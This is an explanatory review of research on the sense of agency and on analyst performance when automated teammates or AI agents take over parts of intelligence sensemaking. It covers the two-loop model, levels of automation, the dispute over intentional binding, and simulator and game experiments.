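# Sense of agency and analyst performance when a machine takes over sensemaking

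## What analysts hand over to a machine teammate

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists study it in laboratories. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ask how it changes when automation takes over part of a job, as the autopilot did in the cockpit. The same question now arises for intelligence analysts and others whose work is sensemaking, which means gathering information from large bodies of evidence and fitting it into an account that explains a situation. In *Beyond Visual Analytics*, Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues (2021) argued that analysts who share this work with a machine must give up some control over the analysis. In their view, this loss can weaken the analysts' sense of agency and harm their performance, especially when the machine fails.

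### One shipment, two loops

Suppose an analyst must judge whether a shipment is suspicious. The manifest lists irrigation pumps. An informant at the port says the crates are too heavy for pumps. A partner agency vouches for the buyer, but the company register shows that the buyer has existed for only four months. Any of these sources may be mistaken, and one may be lying.

In 2005, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card published a widely used model of how analysts handle such problems. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) presents the model together with ten interviews that Susan Hutchins, Pirolli and Card held with intelligence analysts about critical assignments. The model has two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what matters. For the shipment, that means querying port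 records and agency reports, setting the promising ones aside in what Pirolli and Card call a shoebox, and copying the relevant passages into an evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, she develops a mental model that fits the evidence. She arranges the passages, perhaps as a timeline of the voyage, forms hypotheses (smuggled machine tools, ordinary trade, a clerk's mistake), tests them against the file and writes up the one the evidence supports.

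The analyst moves between the loops in both directions. The informant's remark about the weight makes her suspect smuggling, so she goes back to the records to see where the ship called last month.

*Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993) helps to explain why the arrangement matters. It describes how people look for a representation of their data, encode the data in it, notice the items that do not fit, and use those items to find a better representation. For example, an analyst who notices that the buyer's age has no place on a timeline of the voyage might draw a chart of who owns whom and see the case differently. The paper also warns that faster retrieval alone may help very little, because retrieval is only one part of a larger task.

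Hutchins, Pirolli and Card found that time pressure, heavy workload and difficult judgements make the analyst's job hard. The analyst has to decide whether a report is plausible, which source to trust and how much weight to give each item. These judgements are part of both loops. Leaving the informant's report out of the shoebox, for example, already involves judging the informant, so a machine that takes over only the foraging also takes over some of the judging.

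How much judgement an analyst hands over depends on the question. Pirolli reproduces a teaching table from the Joint Military Intelligence College that orders questions from simple requests for information to predictions of future events. The closer a question is to prediction, the more its answer depends on judgement rather than facts. Hutchins, Pirolli and Card cautioned against generalising from any one kind of analyst, and Pirolli calls the two-loop model "notional".

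### From tool to teammate

A machine teammate starts parts of the analysis itself and adapts to the analyst, whereas a tool only executes commands. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a research agenda for US intelligence analysis, similarly distinguishes automated machines, which complete set tasks predictably, from autonomous ones, which can choose a course of action in situations new to them. Traditionally, an analyst designs her own search routines and filters what they return. The National Academies foresaw a machine that learns from those routines and brings up material unasked for the analyst to rate. When a formal report is due, she would select a working hypothesis and the machine would draft the text.

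Coscia and Endert (2025), in *VisPile*, call it a "fundamental shift" for a machine to gather facts and evidence, because analysts used to do that mental work themselves. They designed their system with US intelligence staff. It searches documents, summarises them and extracts relationships, but the analyst still chooses which documents to pile together, and the language model works on those piles. They think this choice supports the analyst's agency.

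Wenskovitch and colleagues describe four roles a person can take beside a machine teammate, and for each they compare an old division of work with a new one.

An Explorer does not yet know what to look for. Under the old division of work, the analyst thought up a direction and did the searching, by reading documents, writing database queries or filtering results. Under the new one, the machine starts some of the searches, recommends datasets and prepares the data so that the values it rates as most relevant are ready for use. It therefore determines what the analyst sees first. In the shipment case, it might offer customs records and never show the company register.

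An analyst with a definite question becomes an Investigator. She used to give the machine a sequence of instructions and get answers to her questions. A machine teammate infers what interests her, retrieves material on its own and displays it in context. It therefore determines what the question is and which evidence is relevant, both of which she used to determine herself. If it infers that she suspects smuggling, it may keep supplying evidence of smuggling.

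Because the machine learns from its user, the analyst also has to be a Teacher. She corrects it explicitly by labelling examples or implicitly through the way she handles documents. She also has more to monitor, because she must check how the output has changed in response to her corrections as well as whether it is accurate. The machine determines what it learns from each correction. If she dismisses one report from the port informant, it may lower the rank of that report, of that informant or of all informants. Wenskovitch and colleagues add that teaching takes time away from building expertise, since someone who teaches an image classifier to tell vehicles from trees learns little about either.

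The Judge decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion. People used to be solely responsible for this decision. A well-developed model can now point out possible bias, conflicting information and lines of inquiry the analyst overlooked, which influences which weaknesses get attention. In the systems Wenskovitch and colleagues consider, the Judge did not help train the model and must reconstruct the model's reasoning afterward from explanations.

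They hold that the analyst gives up control in every role, but their descriptions suggest that she gives up more in some roles than in others. A Teacher gains a means of influence that users of older tools did not have, and a Judge gains a critic. The Explorer and the Investigator lose the most, and their loss is the hardest to see because nothing on the screen shows that the machine never retrieved a report.

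### Supervisory control and the degree of automation

Decades earlier, engineers met a similar arrangement in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. They call it supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system and oversees its work. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to the management of human staff, where a manager gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The supervisor of an automated system works in a cycle: she plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when needed and learns from the experience. With the shipment, the analyst decides what would count as suspicious, tells the machine which routes and firms to watch, monitors what it brings up, overrides it when it drops a relevant report, and revises her instructions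 before the next ship arrives.

In the strict sense of the term, the computer must also close a control loop, responding to new information from its surroundings without waiting for the person. A looser sense covers any computer that makes a complex transformation of data for display. A program that summarises port reports fits only the looser sense, while a teammate that reads its own results and launches the next search comes close to the strict one. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that in both cases the supervisor sees and acts through the computer. An analyst who reads only summaries must therefore detect any errors the system makes using material that the same system supplies.

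*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes how much a machine does using four stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A hospital system acquires information when it alerts staff to abnormal symptoms, analyses it when it combines the symptoms into a diagnosis, selects an action when it recommends a treatment, and carries the action out when it runs the infusion pump.

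Within each stage, the machine can do more or less. At a low level of action selection, it offers the person several options. At a higher level, it carries out its own choice unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest level it acts without involving the person. Researchers later combined stages and levels into the degree of automation, a ranking that rises with later stages and with higher levels within a stage. The shipment task could fall at very different points on this ranking.

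| Stage | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Ranks the reports that match the analyst's query | Chooses the sources, searches continuously and discards what it rates irrelevant |
| Analysing information | Marks names that recur across reports | Weighs the reports and estimates how likely it is that the shipment is suspicious |
| Selecting an action | Does nothing | Orders an inspection unless the analyst objects within an hour |
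| Carrying out the action | Does nothing | Sends the order to the port |

The high setting involves more automation at every stage, so its degree of automation is higher. Other pairs can't be ranked. For example, one machine might do all the searching and weighing but propose no action, while another runs a crude keyword search and then suggests one of two standard actions. The scale ranks levels of automation but doesn't measure the distance between them, and it provides no way to convert a higher level at an early stage into a lower level at a late one.

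It also fits analysts less neatly than pilots. A pilot's job is to act, and the instruments serve that purpose, whereas an analyst usually produces an assessment, which is the counterpart of a diagnosis and belongs to the analysis stage. A machine could take over nearly all of Pirolli and Card's two loops without selecting an action in this sense. Applying cockpit findings to analysts therefore requires deciding whether the "action" is the inspection at the port or the choice of which hypothesis to report.

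### What present AI agents add

In 2021, Wenskovitch and colleagues thought machines were far from creative enough to explore independently. AI agents, which are language models that plan their own steps and use software tools, can explore more independently than earlier machines. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), a paper on military uses, lists abilities that earlier automation lacked, including interpreting radio transcripts, intelligence reports and operators' notes together, and determining when to ask a person for input. An agent that determines when to ask for input takes over part of the supervision, because in Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle the person chooses when to step in.

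*ManiScope* (2026), a system for investigating cryptocurrency manipulation, shows how much an analyst can now delegate. Its analysis agent can send out sub-agents to find support for the user's hypotheses, look for counterevidence and innocent explanations, and test whether a neighbouring hypothesis has concrete support. For the shipment, these sub-agents would do much of the Investigator's work and a good part of the Judge's.

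Delegating this much can remove the points at which a person would check the work. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. GPT-4 tended to merge the steps of Pirolli and Card's model, extracting facts while it selected documents and forming hypotheses while it extracted facts. When the researchers let it go straight to hypotheses, its answers touched on 10 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key but on only six relevant facts, none of them in full. Crowd workers in earlier research had covered 17 facts in full and four hypotheses. Newer models are far more capable, so these scores are out of date, but when a system merges the steps, the analyst still has no shoebox or evidence file to inspect unless someone has designed the system to produce them.

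Intelligence agencies are already handing over such work. The US National Security Agency wants AI to sift its data, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster", according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA has used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement, and that its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Analysts are still experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights, but some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*.

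### The 2021 claim as a causal chain

Wenskovitch and colleagues make their claim about agency in running prose, over roughly a page. Laid out as steps, it has four links:

1. The analyst hands control over part of the sensemaking to the machine.
2. Her sense of agency falls.
3. She monitors the machine less well and corrects it less promptly.
4. When the machine fails, its errors pass into the conclusion.

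In the shipment case, the machine might discard the informant's report as a duplicate. An analyst who feels like a bystander does not ask what the machine discarded, and she clears the ship.

This claim comes from a five-page position paper that its four authors presented at a workshop on trust and expertise in visual analytics. They base their argument about analysts on other people's findings, mostly from psychology laboratories and from research on automation outside analytic work, and report no experiment of their own.

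Wenskovitch and colleagues change what they mean by "agency" during their argument. They first define it as the ability to act independently and make decisions, which is a kind of actual control. A few lines later they write of a feeling of lost agency and attribute poorer monitoring to it. They then turn to research on automation failures, which compared different degrees of automation and measured things such as performance and workload, but not how much in control people felt.

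Handing over sensemaking may also harm performance directly, without first weakening the analyst's sense of agency. An analyst who no longer reads the raw reports may lack the knowledge to spot an error, however she feels about her role. A design that restores the sense of agency should help if losing it is what harms performance. But if the harm comes from lost contact with the evidence, such a design could make matters worse by reassuring an analyst who still cannot see the error.

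### Five things that come apart

Arguments about analysts and machines often fail to distinguish between actual control, the sense of agency, ownership, responsibility and performance. The shipment example shows how each can change without the others.

Actual control is the power to decide or change what happens, whether or not anyone feels it. The analyst has it if she can reopen the discarded reports, alter the search or stop the inspection order. The sense of agency is the feeling of having such power. Researchers ask people about it directly or infer it from intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived interval between a voluntary action and its effect. An "approve" button that changes nothing could still make the analyst feel in control. If she has a veto but never has time to use it, she has control on paper but little sense of agency. Similarly, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026)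 argue on theoretical grounds in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that a person and an AI agent can share an understanding of the situation while the person loses real oversight.

Psychological ownership is a worker's sense that the work is her own. She may feel it strongly after rewriting the machine's draft line by line, even if the machine selected all the evidence in it.

Responsibility means having to answer for the judgement, and an organisation can assign it to someone who had little control. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, Ellis has stressed that people at the CIA will keep making the important decisions. That assurance covers the final decision but leaves open who selects the evidence for it.

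Performance, meaning how good the judgement is, also has two kinds. Routine performance is what person and machine achieve together while the machine works properly. Return-to-manual performance is what the person achieves when she takes the task back after the automation has broken down. An analyst who clears a hundred harmless ships on the machine's advice has an excellent routine record, even if she felt no control over any of the decisions and could not have made them alone. That record does not measure how well she would perform when the machine drops the informant's report.

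## How the sense of agency arises and how it is measured

Whether an analyst feels less in control when a machine takes over part of her work depends on what produces the feeling of control. Psychologists have studied this feeling mainly with simple actions, such as pressing a key that sounds a tone. Even with these actions, people can feel more or less control than they have, as Haggard notes in *Sense of Agency* (2026).

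### From intention to effect

*From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) describes a chain from intention to action to effect. Someone in a hot room intends to cool down, opens the window and feels the cooler air. She hardly notices any sense of agency until the chain breaks, for example if the window opens and the room gets hotter.

The most influential explanation, the comparator model, concerns the link between action and effect. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to an internal model of the limb or machine being controlled. The internal model uses this copy to predict what the person will see and feel. The brain then compares the prediction with the actual sensation. If they match, the person feels that the movement was hers, and the larger the difference, the weaker the feeling. This account is retrospective because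 the comparison can only happen once the effect arrives.

Experiments with false feedback support this idea. Participants moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand that was supposed to copy their movements. When the experimenters made the virtual hand move in a different direction from the real one, or delayed it, participants were more likely to attribute the movement to someone else.

Haggard points to two weaknesses in the model. A perfect match leaves no signal, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of control. People also sometimes conclude after an event that they caused it, without having predicted it, by the same reasoning they would apply to any other event.

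### The ease of choosing

Part of the sense of agency arises before the action. In an experiment by Wenke and colleagues (2010), described by Chambon and colleagues, participants pressed a left or right key to match an arrow on a screen. Just before that arrow appeared, another flashed too briefly for them to notice, pointing the same way or the opposite way. A coloured patch followed each key press. Some colours followed matching arrows and others followed conflicting ones, but participants could not predict the colour from the key they chose. When the arrows matched, participants responded faster and reported more control over the colour that followed.

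To test whether people felt more control after a matching arrow because they noticed they were responding quickly, Chambon and Haggard (2012) changed the timing so that matching arrows slowed them down instead. Participants still felt more control after matching arrows, even though they were slower and made more errors. This suggests that the feeling came from the ease of choosing and not from monitoring their own performance.

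Their actual control over the colours was the same throughout, so Chambon and colleagues call this prospective feeling an illusion of control. They consider the illusion usually helpful, because people who find it easy to choose an action generally also know what it will do.

An analyst may lose that connection between ease and knowledge. A machine that presents one well-argued hypothesis makes choosing easy, which could strengthen her sense of agency even though she knows little about how the machine reached it. But *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most options and the least when they had only one. A single hypothesis could therefore strengthen or weaken her sense of agency. Choosing a key within a second is also very different from choosing an explanation for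 a shipment, so these experiments give a reason to look for both effects but don't show how large they would be.

### Combining the cues

Cue-integration theories bring these influences together. On this view, the brain estimates who caused an event from internal cues, such as motor commands and sensations from the body, and external cues, such as the setting and the presence of other possible causes. A simple version is a weighted average:

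sense of agency = (weight of internal cues × internal evidence) + (weight of external cues × external evidence)

The weights add up to one, and the more reliable kind of cue gets the larger weight. For a key press, the motor command is a very reliable cue. But an analyst who decides that a report is implausible may not move at all, so external cues, such as what the screen shows about who found the report and who ranked it, should count for more.

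Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, consider the comparator model useful for explaining control over one's own body but usually insufficient for events outside it. A driver who shares control with a machine cannot predict every motion of the car, so her sense of agency may depend on a higher-level comparison between what the car does and what she intends. People can feel strong agency when they reach their goal, even if the details of the movement surprise them. By the same reasoning, an analyst could feel in control of searches she did not foresee, as long as they help answer her question.

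### When a thought seems to cause an action

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), proposed that people feel they have willed an action when they interpret their own thought as its cause. They asked the reader to imagine thinking, on a windless day, that a certain tree branch is about to move, and then seeing it move. If this happened again later, most people would begin to feel that they were somehow moving the branch.

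Three conditions produce this feeling. *Priority* requires the thought to come shortly before the action. If the branch had moved first, the thought would only be a memory. *Consistency* requires the thought to match the action, so thinking about the branch would not produce the feeling if something else moved instead. *Exclusivity* requires that no other cause be apparent, so seeing someone shake the branch would end the illusion.

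It is uncertain how soon before an action a thought must come to mind for the action to feel willed. Wegner and Wheatley suggest a limit between 3 seconds, roughly the time before attention wanders, and 30 seconds, about as long as people can hold something in mind without rehearsing it. They took these figures from research on perception and memory, not from measurements of agency. If they are right, even a long-planned action may not feel willed unless the plan comes back to mind just before the action.

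In one experiment modelled on a Ouija board, a partner forced participants to perform an action. Participants who had been thinking about that action just beforehand tended to feel that they had intended it.

Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, in *Vicarious Agency* (2004), gave people a feeling of control over someone else's hands. Each participant stood in front of a mirror with her arms hidden under a smock. A helper behind her put their own arms through the sleeves, where hers would normally appear, and followed 26 recorded instructions, such as waving hello. Sixteen participants heard the instructions through headphones and 17 heard nothing. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who heard the instructions rated their control over the hands at 3.00 on average, compared with 2.05 for the others.

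Even 3.00 is below the middle of the scale, and the instructions did not significantly change how much the arms looked or felt like the participant's own. A further experiment, which relied less on self-report, found that participants who had heard the instructions showed a stronger skin response when the helper snapped a rubber band against his or her own wrist after the movements. Instructions that came after the movements did not produce the feeling of control.

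Wenskovitch and colleagues cite these results along with two studies from 2009. Moore and colleagues found similar benefits of priming in a study of voluntary and involuntary movements. Sato found that the sense of agency depends both on how well the effect matches information given in advance and on how well it matches the person's own prediction. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that telling an analyst what the machine will do next could restore some of her lost sense of agency, particularly while she is searching for evidence. However, participants in the mirror experiment had no control over the hands whether or not they heard the instructions, much like an analyst who learns which search comes next but cannot change it.

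Suppose the machine proposes smuggling before the analyst has any hypothesis about the shipment. Priority fails, so the idea should feel like the machine's. If she then checks the evidence, agrees and reports smuggling, her thought does come before her report and match it, but exclusivity still fails because she can see another possible cause of her conclusion. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) found a comparable effect in people who were helping someone else to communicate. When told that the messages did not come only from their own thoughts, the helpers often credited the other person with what they themselves had done.

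Now suppose that the machine puts the reports that point to smuggling at the top of the list without proposing anything. The analyst reads them and, as far as she can tell, thinks of smuggling by herself. Her thought comes before her conclusion and matches it, and she sees no other cause. She should feel fully in control, although the machine has steered her at least as much as before. Wegner and Wheatley describe a study with the same pattern, in which researchers used magnetic pulses to stimulate one side of the brain's motor area while participants chose which index finger to move. The pulses made participants favour the finger on the opposite side, but they still felt that the choice was theirs. The study gave few details of how the researchers assessed this feeling.

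If the three conditions apply to judgements, open suggestions should weaken the sense of agency more than hidden influence does. That would make the feeling harder to use as a warning sign, because it would weaken more when the analyst can see the suggestion and question it.

### Ratings and intentional binding

The obvious way to measure the sense of agency is to ask participants about it. They may answer yes or no, choose between categories such as "self" and "other", or rate their control from 1 to 7. Ratings address the feeling directly, but they have known biases. Wen and colleagues note that participants who realise that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each one a different rating, even if they feel equally in control throughout. Haggard adds that "Did you do that?" is a strange question when nobody else could have done it.

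Researchers use intentional binding to measure the sense of agency without asking participants about it directly. In the original procedure, participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds and press a key when they like. A tone follows 250 milliseconds later. They report where the hand was when they pressed the key or, in separate blocks, when they heard the tone. They place the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than in trials where each occurs alone, so the two seem closer together than they were.

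Many researchers now use a simpler version, in which participants estimate the length of the interval. The calculation is then:

binding = estimated interval without voluntary action − estimated interval with voluntary action

In this example with invented numbers, the tone always follows the key press by 400 milliseconds. When a motor pulls the participant's finger onto the key, she estimates the interval at 390 milliseconds on average. When she presses the key herself, she estimates 340. Binding is 390 − 340 = 50 milliseconds. A positive result means the interval seemed shorter after the voluntary action, which researchers usually interpret as a greater sense of agency in that condition.

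The measure is noisy, so researchers need many trials and can compare only averages. The result also depends on what happens in the condition without voluntary action. The participant's finger may be moved for her, someone else may press the key, or she may just hear two tones.

Experiments on binding have helped show that prediction and hindsight both contribute to the experience of acting. Moore and Haggard (2008) varied how often a key press produced a tone. When tones were likely, participants perceived the press as closer in time to the expected tone, even on trials where none came. When tones were less likely, this shift occurred only if a tone followed, so the tone must have changed how they perceived a press they had already made.

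### The dispute over binding

The case for using binding to measure agency began with experiments by Haggard and colleagues in 2002. The interval between a movement and the tone that followed it seemed shorter when participants pressed a key voluntarily, and longer when a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger twitch.

Critics think the effect reflects perceived causation. Buehner and Humphreys (2009) found no binding when people acted intentionally but their action did not cause the later event. Buehner (2012) then found binding when a machine, not a person, caused the event. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019) offers an explanation of the twitch result without relying on intention. In this model, once people judge that one event caused another, they perceive the interval between the events as closer to what they expect between a cause and its effect. Because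 people sense the timing of an involuntary twitch less reliably, the same process can lengthen the perceived interval.

In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to remove participants' intention while keeping what they saw and felt the same. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand replay one of their earlier presses, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was equally strong for the presses they made and the replays they watched, although in a follow-up experiment participants reported more agency over the presses they made.

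Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, suspected that earlier experiments had confused agency with the mere presence of a movement. In both of their conditions, participants pressed a key and a symbol on the screen then changed colour. In one condition, the symbols had already been changing colour at random, so the change after the keypress seemed likely to have happened anyway. Participants felt responsible for the change only in the other condition, but binding did not differ between the two. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events that were about equally predictable. Voluntary and passive movements both shortened the perceived interval, but voluntary movements did not shorten it more.

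The most direct reply from the defenders is a replication of the virtual-reality study. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, ran three experiments with 26 participants each. The true intervals were 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, and participants gave these average estimates:

| Experiment | Participant presses | Virtual hand presses | Button moves by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
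| 1. Intervals grouped by length | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| 2. Intervals in random order | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| 3. Random order, participant's own movements replayed | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

Each time, participants' estimates were clearly shorter for their own presses than for the virtual hand's, by 32 to 64 milliseconds. Wiesing and Zimmermann could not establish why their results differed from those of Suzuki and colleagues. They had expected random ordering to pull estimates towards the average and hide the effect, but it did not. They suggested that the earlier study's hand tracking may have been less precise.

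Their replication weakens the finding of equal binding for real and replayed presses. It does not refute the findings of Gutzeit and colleagues or the 2024 comparison with passive movements, because only the participants who pressed the button themselves were moving, and movement alone could account for the difference in binding.

*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), by Zhao, Haggard and three colleagues, gives the defenders broader support by pooling 75 published studies that used the clock procedure. The perceived time of the action shifted modestly, and the perceived time of the outcome shifted by a large amount. Both shifts were greater for more voluntary actions. The outcome shift also varied with the delay, with whether the outcome was pleasant and with the sense through which people perceived it, so a change in binding need not mean a change in agency.

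Other recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether self-reported and implicit measures of agency agree. In *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* (2026), people gazed into a mirror to induce a feeling of detachment, which impaired their sense of agency on both kinds of measure. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports that binding fell as people learned a task, although better performance generally goes with higher ratings of agency. The result most relevant to machine teammates comes from *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), which found that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer.

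Perceived causation almost certainly contributes to binding, and the pooled studies make it likely that voluntary action adds to the effect. This is not enough evidence to infer what an operator feels from binding alone. When ratings and binding disagree, ratings are better evidence of what she feels, despite their biases.

### When the action is a judgement

Binding experiments typically use intervals of less than a second, but when an analyst makes a judgement about a shipment, the effect might be an inspection three weeks later whose results she never hears about. Researchers could measure binding between her click on a search button and the moment the search results appear, but this would concern her control of the interface, not her part in the conclusion. Haggard makes a similar distinction for someone who books an overseas trip by clicking on a website. The traveller controls the click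 and, through it, the trip, but few experiments have examined how the sense of agency works across such levels.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes measuring agency separately at three levels: the decision, the bodily action and the outcome. Kong says there is almost no research on the decision level. There is some evidence that people can feel agency without moving. In an experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2021), participants reported similar agency over a sound whether they believed a movement or a particular thought had triggered it.

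In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's sense of having made a decision without changing measures of their control over the outcome. The proposed test would compare choices people come up with themselves with choices they adopt after an AI agent strongly suggests them. If the prediction holds, an experiment that measures only clicks and their effects could miss the loss of agency in an analyst who no longer feels that her conclusions are her own decisions.

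The delay affects the sense of agency as well as its measurement. Until the analyst learns what was in the crates, she cannot compare the effect of her judgement with her prediction. Her sense of agency must therefore rest on other cues, such as how easily she reached the conclusion and whether she noticed another cause for it. A machine can influence both without giving her more control over the analysis.

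That leaves ratings as the main tool for analytic work. They need to refer to particular parts of the job, because an analyst may feel that she chose some parts, such as the question, but not others, such as the evidence or the hypothesis. The timing of the ratings also matters. Wegner and colleagues note that people are more likely to see themselves as the cause when they have succeeded than when they have failed. If an analyst learns that the crates held machine tools before researchers ask how much control she had, her success may raise her rating. Ratings of agency would then correlate with performance even if feeling in control had not improved her work.

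## What automation does to the sense of agency

Automation can weaken or strengthen the sense of agency. As people hand over more steps of a task to a machine, they report less control over the outcome. But when a machine quietly corrects their mistakes, they sometimes report more control than when they work alone. Most of the evidence comes from flight and driving simulators, a robot arm and simple computer games, all of which respond to actions within seconds.

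### Who chose the heading

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) tested what happens when an autopilot takes over a decision step by step. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, with no particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight along a fixed path. In each trial, another aircraft appeared in the way, marked on the display with a red circle. The participant or the machine then chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and engaged it with a button. A green light and a short sound confirmed the command. After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict.

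The machine always detected the conflict. The other three steps varied:

| Setting | Chooses the heading | Enters the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and entry | Machine | Machine | Participant |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine |

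Each participant completed nine trials in each setting. After every trial, they estimated the delay between the engagement of the command and the message. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With each step towards full automation, participants estimated the delay to be longer and rated their causal involvement lower. Berberian and colleagues interpret the longer estimates as a gradual loss of the sense of agency. They correlated the two measures across the four settings for each participant, and the average correlation was −0.84, so the less involved a participant felt, the longer the delay seemed.

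That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on four pairs of values per person, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly, whatever they measure. The sample of thirteen people is also small. At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, automation had no significant effect on the estimates, although other studies had suggested that binding weakens as delays get longer. Berberian and colleagues propose that each kind of task has its own window in which people expect an effect to follow. They may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

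In the fully automatic setting, participants pressed nothing and timed the delay from the green light. Their longer estimates could therefore reflect the absence of a movement, a problem that critics of binding have raised. The other three settings avoid this problem because participants pressed the same button in each and judged the delay from that press. Only the earlier steps differed, yet the estimates rose and the ratings fell as the machine took over more of them. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing between alternatives and carrying out a plan both contribute to feeling in control of the outcome. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* supports this conclusion with three experiments in which anything that disrupted the selection of an action, such as an ambiguous stimulus, lowered people's judgements of agency.

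This matters to analysts because their final step is often small. Suppose the machine finds the reports about the shipment, connects them and drafts a conclusion, and the analyst signs it. Like the participants who only pressed the button, she can still refuse. But if the finding carries over to judgements, signing will give her a weaker sense of agency than choosing the hypothesis herself. Reserving the last step for a person would then preserve her veto but not much of her feeling of control.

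Berberian and colleagues left it to later research to test whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

### Help that people take credit for

A computer game produced the opposite result. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015), Wen, Yamashita and Asama asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. Each key tap turned the dot by 10 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, the computer secretly helped by ignoring any command that would have turned the dot away from the square when it was already heading roughly towards it.

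The help cancelled about 42 per cent of the students' commands on average. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect when the dot was heading for the square. At delays of 400 or 700 milliseconds, students reached the square sooner with help and rated their control higher. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, when steering was easy, the help changed neither their speed nor their ratings.

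In a statistical model of the results, better performance accounted for the entire effect of the help on students' ratings of control. The lost commands had no separate effect on the ratings, but delay did. With help and a 400-millisecond delay, students performed about as well as they did with no help and a 100-millisecond delay, yet they felt less in control. The model cannot prove that better performance caused the higher ratings, because the researchers measured both without manipulating either directly.

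In their review of driving automation, Wen and colleagues describe a replication by another group in which help raised the sense of agency even though participants knew they were being helped. Being unaware of the help therefore does not fully explain the effect.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which more help stops being welcome. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. The computer shrank their error by a fixed proportion:

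displayed error = (1 − level of automation) × participant's own error

At 90 per cent automation, a cursor that the joystick would have put 200 pixels from the centre appeared 20 pixels away. At 100 per cent, the cursor followed the centre perfectly and the joystick had no effect. In two further conditions, the computer enlarged the error instead. Nobody told the participants about these adjustments. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt and how well they had performed.

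| Change to the participant's error | Felt control, compared with no automation | Perceived performance, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged by 66% | Lower | Lower |
| Enlarged by 33% | No significant difference | Lower |
| Reduced by 33% | Higher | Higher |
| Reduced by 66%, 80%, 85% or 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| Reduced by 95% | Lower | Higher |
| Removed completely | Lower | Higher |

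Ueda and colleagues describe the sense of agency as rising with automation and beginning to decline above 90 per cent. Their comparisons support a slightly weaker claim, because felt control clearly exceeded the manual level only when the computer removed a third of the error. It then stayed close to the manual level up to 90 per cent, where participants still did not feel significantly less in control than when they steered alone.

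The decline seems to have begun when the correction became too large to overlook. In the recorded examples, the participant's own steering strayed further from the target as help increased, perhaps because the screen no longer showed the mistakes. This widened the gap between where the joystick should have put the cursor and where the cursor appeared. In a follow-up analysis, a wider gap went with lower ratings of control.

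Hidden correction could affect an analyst's skills in a similar way. If the machine fixes her searches without telling her, she sees good results and may never discover that she has been asking for the wrong port.

### Contribution and result

These findings are consistent with each other if people judge their control by both what they contributed and how well things turned out. Automation usually reduces their contribution and often improves the result, so whether their sense of agency rises or falls depends on which change they notice more and how much weight they give it.

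In the games, participants kept acting throughout and had a visible goal. They could see at once that things were going well, but could not easily separate the computer's corrections from their own steering. In the flight simulator, the machine visibly took over whole steps. Berberian and colleagues analysed the two measures of agency but not how often the manoeuvres succeeded, so it is unclear whether automation gave participants a better result to take credit for.

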